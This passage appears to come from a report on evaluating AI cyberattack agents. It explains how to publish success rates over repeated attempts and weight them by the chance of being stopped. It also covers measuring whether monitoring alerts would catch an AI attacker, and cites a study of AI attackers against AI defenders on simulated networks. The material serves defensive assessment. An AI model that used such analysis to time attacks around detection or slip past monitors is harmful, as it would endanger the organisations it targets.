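Testers can publish the success rates within one attempt, within two, within three, and so on, instead of choosing a single number of attempts. An assessor can then combine these rates with any chance d that each failure ends the series. An attacker who keeps failing gets exactly k attempts with probability d(1 − d)^(k−1), so the overall chance of success is the average of the published rates, weighted by these probabilities.

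With d = 0.24, the first point on the curve gets 24% of the weight, the second 18% and the third 14%. The first five points get three quarters of the weight, and everything after the tenth gets 6%. Testers who want to inform the owners of defended systems should therefore measure the start of the curve precisely before extending it to k = 100.

The curve also allows for targets that differ in difficulty, which a single average can't do. Suppose the average success rate is 30% because each attempt has a 60% chance against half of all targets and no chance against the others. The curve starts at 30%, rises to 42% at the second attempt, and levels off at 50%. Weighting its points with d = 0.24 gives an overall chance of 43%, whereas a calculation from the 30% average alone would give 64%.

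#### Stopping at the first serious alert

None of these measures shows whether a successful run would have revealed the attacker. Testers could connect ordinary monitoring software to the simulated network and end each run at the first serious alert. This would measure the chance of success against a defender who reacts instantly to every such alert. Most real defenders are slower, so the figure would usually be too low. It would also depend on the software. With the basic system in AISI's exercise, for example, no run would have ended early.

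*Synthetic APTs* (2026) comes close to this. It tests five styles of AI attacker against an AI defender on two simulated networks and records the time from the attacker's first visible action to the first detection. A detection can be an alert, a response or just a log entry. Ending a run at a log entry would be far too strict, because many companies collect logs that nobody reads.

Testers would learn more by letting the runs continue and recording the time and seriousness of every alert. Each company could then apply its own chance of responding. If a successful run sets off three serious alerts, and a company has an independent 24% chance of stopping the attack after each one, the run would have succeeded 44% of the time. At a company that responds to half of its alerts, it would have succeeded one time in eight. The attacker in such a test never has to cope with a defender's response,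 so testers would still need some runs against live defenders.
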